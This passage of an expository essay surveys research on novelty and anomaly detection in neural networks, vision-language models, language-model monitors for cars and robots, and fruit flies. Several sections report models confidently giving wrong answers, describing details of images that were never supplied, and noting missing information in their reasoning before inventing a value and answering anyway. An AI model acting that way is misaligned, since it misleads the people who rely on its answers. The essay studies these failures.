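The colon network's effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1. With the Mahalanobis distance, ResNet-50's average false-alarm rate fell from 25.55% to 13.94% for other domains and from 70.12% to 59.07% for unseen classes. The teacher alone had rates of 1.09% for other domains and 81.21% for unseen classes, nearly the same contrast as in the earlier study. Average classification accuracy did not fall, though accuracy on yoga poses fell by 4.1 points. The gains were smaller when the task network was itself a DINOv2,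 presumably because the teacher provided less new information.

The teacher is bad at spotting unseen classes, so it is a little surprising that it helps the student spot them, possibly because the student combines the teacher's general distinctions with what it has learned about the classes. Even so, a detector that flags 59% of familiar inputs to catch 95% of new ones is not a practical safeguard, and the paper describes this part of the problem as largely unsolved.

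### Random features

DINOv2 needed an enormous collection of pictures. A much cheaper idea is to use features that nobody has trained at all. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues used them to reward game-playing programs for reaching unfamiliar screens. Their method works as follows:

1. Create a network with random weights and never train it. This is the target.
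2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs on the screens that the program has seen.
3. Score a new screen by the squared difference between the two networks' outputs.

The target's outputs have no meaning and serve only as something for the predictor to learn to predict. The predictor should be accurate on screens like those it was trained on and inaccurate on others.

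A miniature version for the invented car shows what the method can pick up. Suppose the car records brightness *b* and the height *h* of the road surface above the map, in centimetres. The target's random weights happen to give the output 2*b* − 3*h*, and the predictor starts out as 0.5*b* + *h*. Every training road has a height of 0. Training therefore corrects the predictor's first weight to 2 but never changes the second, because a wrong weight on height makes no difference when the height is 0. On a new road, the squared difference is

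(2*b* + *h* − 2*b* + 3*h*)² = 16*h*².

A dry road scores 0, and water 30 cm deep scores 14,400. The car has detected the flood without labels, pictures of floods or general knowledge of roads. This counts against the strong claim, at least for novelties that show up this plainly in the inputs.

However, the same car gives a score of 0 to any brightness at the usual height, even a new and blinding glare, because the predictor has learned a rule that holds for all brightnesses. If the car also recorded the colour of lane markings, and that colour had never varied in training, a new shade of paint could score as high as a flood. Even with random weights, there is still a choice of which differences count, and it now depends on what the sensors record and how the predictor generalises.

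Burda and colleagues' program did better than the average human at Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are so rare that earlier programs had made little progress. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably reach, it kept interacting with dangerous objects such as moving skulls. Burda and colleagues suggested that close encounters with danger stayed novel because the program seldom survived them. Detecting something unusual did not determine how to respond to it, and because the program was rewarded for novelty, it approached dangers that a safety engineer would want it to avoid. The method is less eccentric than it sounds, since fruit flies also seem to recognise new smells with partly random connections.

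#### The noisy TV

Other programs of the time were rewarded when they failed to predict the next screen. Such a program may stop exploring a maze when it finds a television that changes channels at random, because it can never predict the next picture. This is called the noisy-TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television into a simulated maze and found that it greatly slowed the program's search for the goal.

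Random network distillation removes part of the problem because the target's output depends only on the current screen, so the predictor does not have to predict the next one. If the television has 20 fixed pictures, the predictor soon learns all 20 and their scores fall. But if every picture is new, the scores fall only as far as the predictor can generalise from old pictures to new ones. If it can't, the scores stay high and the program keeps watching the television indefinitely.

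The detector correctly flags each picture as new, but it has no indication that the pictures don't matter. Streets are full of things that act like noisy televisions, such as advertising screens, moving leaves and other people's clothes. An engineer can raise the threshold until the car ignores them, but the car may then also ignore a hazard with a lower novelty score. If the threshold stays low, every car in the fleet will raise false alarms.

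### Networks that preserve distances

Distance-preserving networks address feature collapse more directly, by forbidding the network to merge inputs that differ. For any two inputs *x* and *x*′, the network's features *f* have to satisfy

*L*₁ × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≤ distance(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ≤ *L*₂ × distance(*x*, *x*′),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are positive constants. The left side stops different inputs from collapsing together. The right side stops tiny changes from causing huge jumps. Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed a constraint of this kind as a cure for the collapse they had found.

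Designers approximate it by building the network from layers that each add a limited correction to their input. If the correction can change any distance by at most half, each layer multiplies distances by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. After ten layers, the combined factor can range from about 0.001 to 58. Two different inputs can't have exactly the same representation, but one difference can still shrink a thousandfold while another grows.

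The larger difficulty is that pixel distance can rank a trivial change above an important one. Take a grey picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. If a cloud darkens every pixel by 0.05, the new picture is at a distance of √(1,000,000 × 0.05²), or 50, from the original. If a child steps into the road and changes 800 pixels by 0.5 each, the distance is √(800 × 0.5²), or about 14. A network that preserved these distances perfectly would keep the child detectable but still rank the cloud as the bigger novelty.

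These networks therefore address step 3 of the argument, that training drops information, but not the middle claim. The detector still has to treat a few hundred pixels in the road as more important than a million slightly darker ones.

### Do richer features help or harm?

If no single distance is right, better features might still arrange pictures so that ordinary distances are meaningful. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022) pursued this idea in *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*. Using features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, they scored each picture by its distance to the nearest familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, the AUROC averaged 0.971. Further training on the normal pictures raised it to 0.984. RotNet, an older method that learned only from the normal pictures, had an AUROC of 0.901.

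But general training did not always produce useful distances. Another network, trained to fill in missing patches of pictures, had an AUROC of only 0.781 on the same test. The images it placed closest together tended to share colours rather than subjects. DINO also did poorly on busy scenes, with an AUROC of 0.615 when photographs of vehicles were normal and bicycles were anomalies. For data in tables, such as lists of measurements, none of the learned features tested worked better than the original numbers.

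The paper also warns, as Cohen and colleagues do with their example of faces, that the differences that matter depend on the user. A company looking for new car models would treat unusual driving as a false alarm.

A year later, in *No Free Lunch*, Reiss and colleagues made this worry their main argument. They presented a theorem that irrelevant attributes dilute the one that matters, and they also ran experiments. The simplest used medical records with eight attributes, treating healthy patients as normal and people with diabetes as anomalies. The researchers added the attributes in order of relevance. Detection improved as they added the first four, but each of the other four, which would be expected to help least, made it worse.

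They then tested features from DINO and other networks on pictures in which they could choose the attribute that made an anomaly. They compared nearest neighbours with a linear classifier that had also seen labelled anomalies. For DINO's features, the AUROCs were:

| What makes the picture an anomaly | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier trained on anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| A different person | 1.000 | 1.000 |
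| A different facial expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| A different hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| A different style of beard | 0.606 | 0.942 |

The features contained most of the information needed to recognise an unusual beard, but a detector based on plain distance could use very little of it, because pictures of faces also differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues also found that features contain more information than a detector can find in them.

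Training a network on the relevant attribute helped even without any examples of anomalies. In a harder version of the test, with many normal expressions and one anomalous one, the researchers trained a network to label the expressions of the normal faces. Nearest-neighbour detection then had an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.553 when the labels gave each person's identity instead. Choosing an attribute takes far less than understanding faces, but with the wrong attribute, detection was barely better than chance (0.5).

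The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In CIFAR-10, the anomalies are different kinds of object, and DINO's features happen to place different kinds of object far apart, so the features provide guidance that nobody had to state. This match disappears when the anomaly is a beard. Richer features increase the number of novelties that some detector could find, but they also add irrelevant differences that can mislead a simple detector. Which effect is larger depends on whether the features emphasise the differences that make something novel.

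Two recent papers try to deal with the irrelevant differences directly. *NFAD* (2026) looks for defects when other conditions, such as the appearance of normal items, have also changed. Without using labels, it estimates the directions in which harmless changes move the features and removes them before scoring. This improved detection under changed conditions. However, the method can't fully separate defects from harmless changes, because the direction that distinguishes a defect from a normal patch may also be a direction of harmless change. Removing all of these directions worked for deciding whether a defect was present but was too crude for locating it.

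*Covariant Contrastive Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Anomaly Detection* (2026) studies a statistical test for weak signals hidden in background data. When the test did not account for known sources of harmless variation, background shifts and real signals both raised the score, so the test could not reliably distinguish them. A version that modelled the variation, using features trained for the purpose, stayed sensitive to small signals. This version required knowledge of how the background could vary, but not of what the signal would look like. This is about the best case for defenders of detection, and it suits a laboratory, where people have studied the background for years, better than an open road.

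### What a perfect detector would miss

All this work assumes that a good enough novelty detector would make a system safe. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by simulating a perfect detector. They knew which test pictures were novel, so they flagged all of those and accepted the rest. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors the simulated detector caught.

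The experiments used two types of network and three sets of familiar pictures, and paired each set with nine kinds of novelty, making 54 tests. Three kinds were new classes, three were changed conditions (brightness, blur and coarse pixels), and three were deliberate attacks on the network. In the median test with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed more under changed conditions and attacks. The missed errors were ordinary mistakes on familiar pictures.

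The share of errors that a perfect novelty detector misses depends heavily on how many of the pictures are novel. One of their networks classified familiar CIFAR-10 pictures with 93.7% accuracy. If it receives 10,000 familiar pictures and 10,000 from new classes, it makes 630 errors on the familiar pictures and gets all of the new ones wrong, so a perfect detector misses about 6% of the errors. If only 100 of 10,000 pictures are novel, which is closer to everyday use, the network makes about 624 errors on the familiar pictures and 100 on the novel ones, and the same detector misses 86% of the errors.

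A network is often still right under changed conditions, so a perfect novelty detector also rejects correct answers. At the brightness level that Guérin and colleagues treated as novel, the network still classified 55.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and a perfect detector would have rejected all of those answers. This doesn't happen when the novelty is a new class, because the network has no label for that class and can't classify it correctly.

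Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge detectors by the errors they catch rather than the novelties they flag. Judging six real detectors this way changed their ranking. They also tried using only the training pictures that the network had classified correctly as the detector's examples of normal operation. For one simple detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in correct answers rejected.

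An operator who wants to know when to trust a system needs to catch both errors on unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes on familiar ones. Defenders of novelty detection can fairly answer that it was never meant to catch ordinary mistakes, which engineers can measure and reduce before the system goes into use. But the operator still needs to catch those that remain, and unfamiliarity is a poor guide to them. In Guérin and colleagues' examples, the network recognised a cat in a badly overexposed picture and mistook a frog for a ship in a normal one. To accept the first result and reject the second, a monitor would need some information about cats and frogs.

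## Experiments with language and vision-language models

Models trained on much of the internet have information about cats, frogs and nearly everything else that appears in photographs. In experiments, however, they often give answers that don't use the relevant information they contain. If broad knowledge were enough to detect novelty, such a model would detect odd things without special help, and it could monitor a system that has less information.

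A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. It usually has an image encoder that turns the picture into numbers, an adapter that converts those numbers into a form a language model can use, and the language model itself, which writes the answer. Sometimes the encoder drops a difference between pictures, which is called feature collapse. If the answer is wrong even though the encoder kept the difference, the problem is elsewhere.

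### Pictures that CLIP barely distinguishes

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder. The captions CLIP was trained on seldom mention which way a dog is facing, so training did little to make the encoder record it.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of pictures that look different to people but have nearly the same CLIP embedding. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

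They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model had to answer correctly for both pictures to get credit for a pair, so guessing would earn 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. A model can do worse than guessing by giving the same answer for both pictures, since one of those answers is always wrong.

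Those models date from 2023, but larger encoders of the same type had similar trouble. Tong and colleagues tested ten of them on 135 pairs covering nine kinds of visual difference. The original CLIP matched 19.3% of the pairs with the right descriptions, and the best encoder matched 39.3%. The largest had five times as many parameters as the best but matched only 33.3%. More data and larger networks helped only with differences in colour and appearance and differences in an object's state or condition.

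Researchers still use these pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports scores of 12.6% and 17.8% for two of the original CLIP encoders. One existing method of further training on captioned photographs raised the lower score to 17.0%, from 17 pairs to 23.

The encoder's weaknesses seem to carry over to the complete models. For two models built on CLIP, the encoder's scores across the nine kinds of difference correlated with the complete model's scores at above 0.7. Tong and colleagues also mixed DINOv2's features into one such model. The model got better at visual details until DINOv2 supplied about three quarters of the mixture, but it got worse at following instructions.

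These pairs show that a very broadly trained encoder can represent two pictures almost identically even when any person can tell them apart. They do not show how often this happens, because Tong and colleagues searched for failures. Their search also relied on DINOv2, so it could not find differences that both networks miss. An operator who wants to know what one representation is missing needs another representation that captures it.

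Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, which may be enough for a classifier trained to look for one particular difference. The experiments on altered objects test this possibility more directly.

### Familiar objects with one thing changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in pictures of well-known things. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, removed stars from flags and took pieces off chessboards. Optical illusions and patterned grids brought the total to 1,392 pictures. They then asked models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

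Five models from 2025 made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. On altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and only 2.12% for animals. About three quarters of all answers would have been correct for the unaltered version. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14%, while telling the models to rely only on what they could see raised it by less than 2 percentage points.

Vo and colleagues ran the test five times with two models, which got about 18% of the answers right and rated their confidence at 91% on average. A detector that relied on these ratings would have accepted nearly every error.

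#### Where the extra leg disappears

Vo and colleagues then looked for information about leg count inside a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. They trained linear classifiers on its internal activations at three points to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones.

| Where the answer comes from | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the image encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
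| Classifier after the adapter | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The complete model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The complete model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although even its last layer contained enough information to do much better.

Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects with what it has memorised. But the model still did poorly on the rectangles, where there is no usual number to memorise, so it must also have a more general difficulty with counting. The animal classifiers may have had an unfair advantage too, because an image generator added the extra legs and a classifier could learn to recognise traces of the editing.

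Even so, the result shows that the weak claim describes only a minimum requirement, because a system can have the relevant feature without using it.

#### What a warning adds

A separate novelty detector would, at best, signal to the model that something about the picture is unusual. Vo and colleagues came close to testing how much such a warning helps. They showed two models two labelled pictures, one of a normal animal and one of an altered animal, then asked about a third picture. In one version, they also described the labels as verified and added a hint that the animal in the third picture had an unusual number of legs.

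| What the model receives | GPT-4.1: right count | GPT-4.1: usual count | o4-mini: right count | o4-mini: usual count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 9.5% | 79.7% | 0.2% | 97.3% |
| Two labelled examples | 25.3% | 70.7% | 1.8% | 80.5% |
| Examples called verified, and the hint | 60.8% | 30.4% | 8.3% | 13.0% |

The hint helped GPT-4.1 a great deal. o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual count, but it seldom found the right one and gave another wrong number instead. That is still progress if the only aim is to stop the system from acting on a false assumption, but the hint is not enough if the system has to carry on with the task.

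The same paper contains evidence against the strong claim that detection needs as much understanding as acting well does. Moondream-2B, a tiny model by current standards, has a counting function that marks the position of each item. It counted the animals' legs correctly 74.4% of the time, while GPT-5, which knows far more about animals, did so 4.8% of the time. In the two families of open models that Vo and colleagues compared, the larger model gave the usual answer more often than the smaller one. Looking at each leg in turn requires very little knowledge of animals, and having too much knowledge seems to have been a handicap in these tests.

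However, that skill may have to be taught separately for each kind of object. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small models on simple computer-drawn animals with varying numbers of legs. Their scores on Vo and colleagues' animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the training method, but the training did not help with other objects. A defender of the strong claim would expect the same pattern with dangers on the road.

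#### Newer models

The average of 17% is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-5, released later in 2025, scored 30.7% on the full test and 84.7% on its chessboards. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) collects other visual and verbal tasks on which models do surprisingly badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35%, 60% and 60% on its three groups of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84%. GPT-5.2 scored only 2 to 6 points higher than GPT-5 in each group. Researchers still study the problem, and *CounterCount* (2026) introduced a counting test of 554 picture pairs and ran it on models as recent as GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5.

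Recent models can fail even when the problem with the input is obvious, such as a missing picture. The technology news site The Decoder describes a test called Phantom-0, which consists of 200 questions about pictures that aren't supplied. All the leading models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described nonexistent visual details in more than 60% of cases. When the researchers added instructions like those commonly used in evaluations, the rate rose to between 90% and 100%.

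A missing picture is about as abnormal as an input can be, and one line of ordinary code could check for it. So a program with no understanding can detect a novelty that a very knowledgeable model misses. But the code works only because a programmer anticipated the missing picture, and putting the height sensor in the invented car took the same kind of knowledge.

### Names that a model recognises

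Language models also make up facts about people and things that did not appear in their training data. Sometimes they decline to answer instead, so something inside them must distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, at least roughly. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found part of the mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google.

Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name. The search went as follows:

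1. Ask the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. Count a name as known if the model gets at least two facts right, and as unknown if it gets them all wrong. Discard the names in between.
2. Record which directions are active when the model reaches the end of each name.
3. For each direction, subtract the share of known names that activate it from the share of unknown names that do.
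4. Choose the direction whose lowest score across the four types of name is highest.

Suppose a direction is active on 5% of known names of every type, and on 80% of unknown players, 75% of unknown films, 70% of unknown cities and 60% of unknown songs. Its scores are 75, 70, 65 and 55 points, and step 4 takes the lowest of these, 55, as its rating. A direction that worked perfectly for players but not at all for songs would get a rating of 0. Reversing the subtraction in step 3 finds a direction that is more active on known names.

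The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. The direction for unknown names was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men", while the direction for known names was active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues found similar directions in another company's model, Llama 3.1 8B.

These directions affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined when asked about a famous basketball player. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" direction had a weaker effect, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had said it could not identify.

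Ferrando and colleagues also explained part of how this works. Some components in later layers attend to the name and extract facts about it. Strengthening the "unknown" direction makes these components attend less to the name, and strengthening the "known" direction makes them attend to it more.

So a model can have a signal for familiarity that is separate from the facts. This helps defenders of detection, because the signal for Wilson Brown requires no knowledge of him, though it does require having learned many other names. Similarly, the image classifier in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment got better at detecting new classes after learning 80 extra ones.

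The same mechanism could let a familiar name suppress a justified "I don't know", because the signal depends on the name rather than on the fact being asked about. A model may recognise a footballer but have no information about where his sister went to school. If his name activates the "known" direction strongly enough, the model may name a school anyway. A question about a schoolteacher called Michael Jordan would cause the same problem. Conversely, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the "unknown" direction, although readers can guess who is meant.

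The model's answers about its own knowledge are less reliable than this internal signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. They also looked for a direction that would distinguish questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. The best one had an AUROC of 0.732, which is much better than guessing, but an operator who used it to catch most of the errors would also reject many correct answers.

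### Questions that have no answer

Recognising names is a fairly narrow skill. A system that works among people also has to notice when a request leaves out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, which nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight.

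Their test contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack information, some rest on a false premise, some ask about events after the model's training, and some have no agreed answer. The researchers also made more questions by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. They mixed in answerable questions so that a model could not do well by always declining to answer. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time.

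In a test of 20 models, how well they abstained ranged from nearly perfect on one set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average, although larger models usually do much better on ordinary questions.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that this training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average. Correct abstention fell even in mathematics, which the training had concentrated on. When allowed to reason at greater length, one of the reasoning models solved more of the answerable problems but was no better, and sometimes worse, at declining the unanswerable ones.

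The reasoning often contained doubts. A model might write that information seemed to be missing, then make up a value and give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, yet fail to abstain from answering. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores separately whether the response identifies the missing condition and whether the model then abstains.

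Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models fail to abstain because of their training rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so a model maximizes its score by never abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, where *p* is the chance of being right, and abstaining is better whenever *p* is below 50%. On this account, the failure to abstain comes more from the rewards than from a lack of understanding. A prompt describing when to abstain improved the results, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

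#### Later replications

The finding about reasoning has held up reasonably well. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with ordinary versions and again found that the reasoning models were worse at abstaining. They wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention, which is further evidence that the problem lies partly in the rewards.

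Robots have the same difficulty. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave leading vision-language models 6,069 pictures with instructions for a robot, some of which the robot could not or should not carry out as stated. The models rarely abstained. They did so mostly because the object in the instruction was missing, and seldom because the instruction could refer to several objects. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 abstained at similar rates, and more reasoning made them abstain less.

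Training models on examples of when to abstain is an obvious remedy, but it can teach them to rely on the wording of the question. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), models trained this way had learned which wordings tended to come with "I don't know". They gave the same answer to the same question in different rooms, whether or not the room contained what they needed, and a simple classifier that read only the question did just as well. This looks like good detection on a test with similar wordings, but it would be of little use to a robot in somebody's kitchen.

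Unanswerable questions also test whether a system can at least recognise when to stop, although they need not be novel, since people often ask about a dose for their dog without giving its weight. The evidence poses a problem for both sides of the argument. Noticing that a dose depends on weight takes some understanding of medicine, as the strong claim would predict, but the models that understood more did not stop more often.

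### Language models as monitors

A language model may still be useful as a monitor for another system, because its designers can give it the sole task of finding trouble. In Elhafsi and colleagues' *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), the trouble consists of ordinary things in unusual combinations, such as a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights or a billboard with a realistic picture of a stop sign. Both examples reconstruct cases that had confused Tesla cars.

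Every object in these scenes is familiar, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar ones has nothing to find. Elhafsi and colleagues instead turned the camera image into a written description and asked a language model whether anything in it might cause the car to make a mistake. The model correctly identified the traffic light as cargo and out of its usual position, and it classified ordinary stop signs and traffic lights as normal.

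This required knowledge of the world, because the monitor had to recognize that something carried on a truck was not controlling the traffic, and nobody had given it pictures of such trucks to learn from. However, a few chosen scenes cannot establish how often the monitor would miss a danger or stop a car for no reason, and an operator would need to know both rates before relying on it.

In one set of variations on a task in their tests with a simulated robot arm, the arm succeeded in 114 runs and failed in 136. One detector put 90% of the successful runs and 83% of the failed ones in the same category. Another split each group almost evenly between the two categories. Neither detector's output was much use for predicting whether the arm would fail, whatever it revealed about the scene. Guérin and colleagues found the same gap between novelty and error with image classifiers.

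The written description is also a representation, and the monitor can use only the details that the description includes. Suppose the invented car's description of a flooded underpass reads "road, kerb, two parked cars". A language model may find nothing wrong, even if its training data covered what water does to engines, because the description omits the water. The weak claim therefore applies to the monitor as much as to the driver.

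#### Speed

Large language models can take seconds to answer. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 42 metres during a three-second wait for an answer, but it could have stopped in 14 metres by braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared.

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha and colleagues (2024) divide the work between a fast detector and a slower language model. The detector compares the embedding of the current scene with embeddings from earlier, ordinary driving. If the scene is too different, the language model works out what to do while the vehicle keeps to a course from which it can still reach a safe fallback. In two simulated runs, the detector raised the alarm 2.0 and 3.0 seconds after the start. The odd object may not have been visible from the beginning, so these figures are not reaction times.

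The quality of the embeddings mattered again. Sinha and colleagues first used embeddings of an object detector's raw scene descriptions, but these did not beat GPT-4V reasoning about the scene step by step. They then tried preparing the descriptions differently and using CLIP embeddings of the images themselves. CLIP is fast, but a monitor that uses it will also struggle with CLIP-blind pairs.

The fast detector's threshold matters because the slow model is consulted only when the detector flags a scene. If the detector checks the scene twice a second and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary scenes, it raises 72 false alarms an hour. The slow model might dismiss nearly all of them, but each would still cause a brief change of course. Raising the threshold reduces these interruptions, but any danger the detector misses never reaches the slow model, which could have understood it.

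#### Does moving the understanding count?

Putting a knowledgeable monitor beside a simpler system is a reasonable engineering answer, but it means accepting much of the argument that detecting novelty requires understanding. The combined system still needs that understanding, which the monitor supplies from a different computer.

Monitoring may still take less work than driving, and one general model could monitor many different machines. The monitor has to distinguish a traffic light carried on a truck from a working signal, but it does not have to steer or choose the best lane. This division fits well with the middle claim, that detection needs knowledge of which differences matter.

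The benefit of a monitor depends heavily on whether it and the car make different mistakes. Suppose the car fails to react to 10% of dangers and the monitor misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 1% of dangers get past both. If the two systems share an image encoder and fail on exactly the same scenes, 10% still get past both, because the monitor catches none of the dangers the car misses. Real pairs of systems will fall somewhere in between.

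The experiment with o4-mini also shows why the acting model should not decide when to consult its helper. Vo and colleagues gave it tools to zoom in on and crop pictures. It used them on only 30% of the questions and got 52% of those right, compared with 25% overall. Those questions may have been easier, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. But a model that is confident in a wrong answer is unlikely to check it, and an external rule could force it to look more closely regardless of its confidence.

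### Watching outcomes instead of scenes

A monitor that tracks outcomes can compare a prediction with what happens next, or measure whether the system is getting closer to its goal.

Suppose the invented car predicts how quickly it will slow down when the driver system eases off the power, and does so ten times a second. On dry road, the prediction errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared. Shallow water slows the car by an extra 0.15 metres per second squared, which is only 1.5 standard deviations, so a single reading does not justify an alarm.

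The monitor can average 16 readings. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.1 ÷ √16, or 0.025, so the water shifts the average by 6 standard deviations. With a threshold of 4.5 standard deviations, the monitor would detect the water in about 93% of batches of 16 readings. If the errors are normally distributed, it would raise a false alarm about once in 130 hours of driving.

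That is an excellent detector, and it needs no camera, but it is slow. Sixteen readings take 1.6 seconds, by which time a car moving at 10 metres per second is 16 metres into the water. Averaging fewer readings would raise the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms or more misses.

Checking progress is even simpler. A robot fetching a cup might push against a glass door that its camera does not register. Every picture looks normal, but the distance to the cup has not changed for 20 seconds. A monitor with a clock and a measure of distance can detect this without a concept of glass. It would also detect a jammed wheel or a locked gate, which is an advantage over detectors that need a feature for each hazard.

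Outcomes can be easier to check because the goal already determines which differences matter. The wallpaper may be entirely new to the robot, but it doesn't affect the distance to the cup. So the operator supplies the knowledge that the middle claim requires by stating the goal, which they had to do anyway.

Stating the whole goal is harder. A robot that knocks over a vase on its way still scores well by this measure, as does one that fetches the wrong cup if the monitor checks only its position. The operator would have to list the harms to avoid, and could not list unforeseen ones. Monitors that compare predictions with results catch more kinds of problems, but they also react to events that are merely hard to predict, such as gusts of wind, which is a form of the noisy-TV problem.

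A more basic limit is timing, because the effects of a mistake can appear too late to prevent harm. If a car brakes for a stop sign on a billboard, a progress monitor will detect that the car has stopped on an open road, but only after the car behind has had to react. The dog's owner may not see the effects of a wrong dose for days. When a car hits a pedestrian, the outcome is obvious, but detecting it then is too late to help that pedestrian.

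Near misses also leave no bad outcome to detect. A car that passes 30 centimetres from a child hidden behind a van records a smooth, punctual journey. Plaut and colleagues model this difficulty with an agent that never observes how likely each action was to cause a catastrophe. Outcome monitors can therefore work with little understanding of the scene when mistakes show up quickly and the system can undo them. When the first mistake would be fatal, something has to recognise the danger in the scene beforehand.

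## Studies of people and animals

Animals also have to notice some dangers before any harm occurs, and they differ greatly in how much they understand. If an animal that understands almost nothing can detect novelty, then detection does not require understanding. Understanding is also not sufficient if people who know a subject well still miss glaring oddities in it.

### How a fruit fly signals a new smell

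A new smell makes a fruit fly alert, and the reaction fades as the smell becomes familiar. The reaction depends on an output neuron called MBON-α′3, which responds strongly to new smells. When neuroscientists silenced this neuron, new smells no longer made the flies alert.

Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues (2018), in *A neural data structure for novelty detection*, describe how the signal arises:

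1. About 50 types of receptor respond to the smell, so it starts out as a list of 50 numbers.
2. The fly's brain rescales these numbers so that their average is nearly the same for every smell and every concentration.
3. About 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells each add up the signals from a random selection of about six receptor types.
4. An inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of the Kenyon cells. The remaining 100 or so form the smell's tag.
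5. MBON-α′3 has connections from 350 of the Kenyon cells, and any one smell activates about 20 of those. The neuron adds up their signals, weighting each by the strength of its connection.
6. The 20 active connections then weaken, and the other 330 get slightly stronger.

Each exposure therefore weakens the response to that smell but hardly affects the response to smells with other tags. Suppose every connection starts with a strength of 1, and one exposure reduces the active ones to 0. Dividing the response by 20 then gives the same smell a score of 0. A smell that shares 15 of its 20 cells with the first scores 0.25. An unrelated smell shares about one cell on average, so it scores about 0.94.

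Dasgupta and colleagues compare this to a Bloom filter, which lets a program check whether it has met an item before without storing the items. A program that indexes the web might use one to avoid visiting the same page twice. For each address it visits, the program turns off a few switches in a long row, chosen by a fixed formula. If any of an address's switches is still on, the page is definitely new. If they are all off, the program treats the page as familiar, although visits to other addresses may have turned them off. The filter's only possible mistake is therefore to treat something new as familiar, which is the worse mistake for a safety system.

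An ordinary Bloom filter treats all new items as equally new, while the fly's response depends on how similar a smell is to earlier ones. Both can fill up. In the example above, if no connection ever recovered, a dozen unrelated smells would reduce about half of the 350 connections to zero, and a completely new smell would then score only about 0.5. Recovery prevents this, but it also makes a smell novel again when the fly has not met it for a long time.

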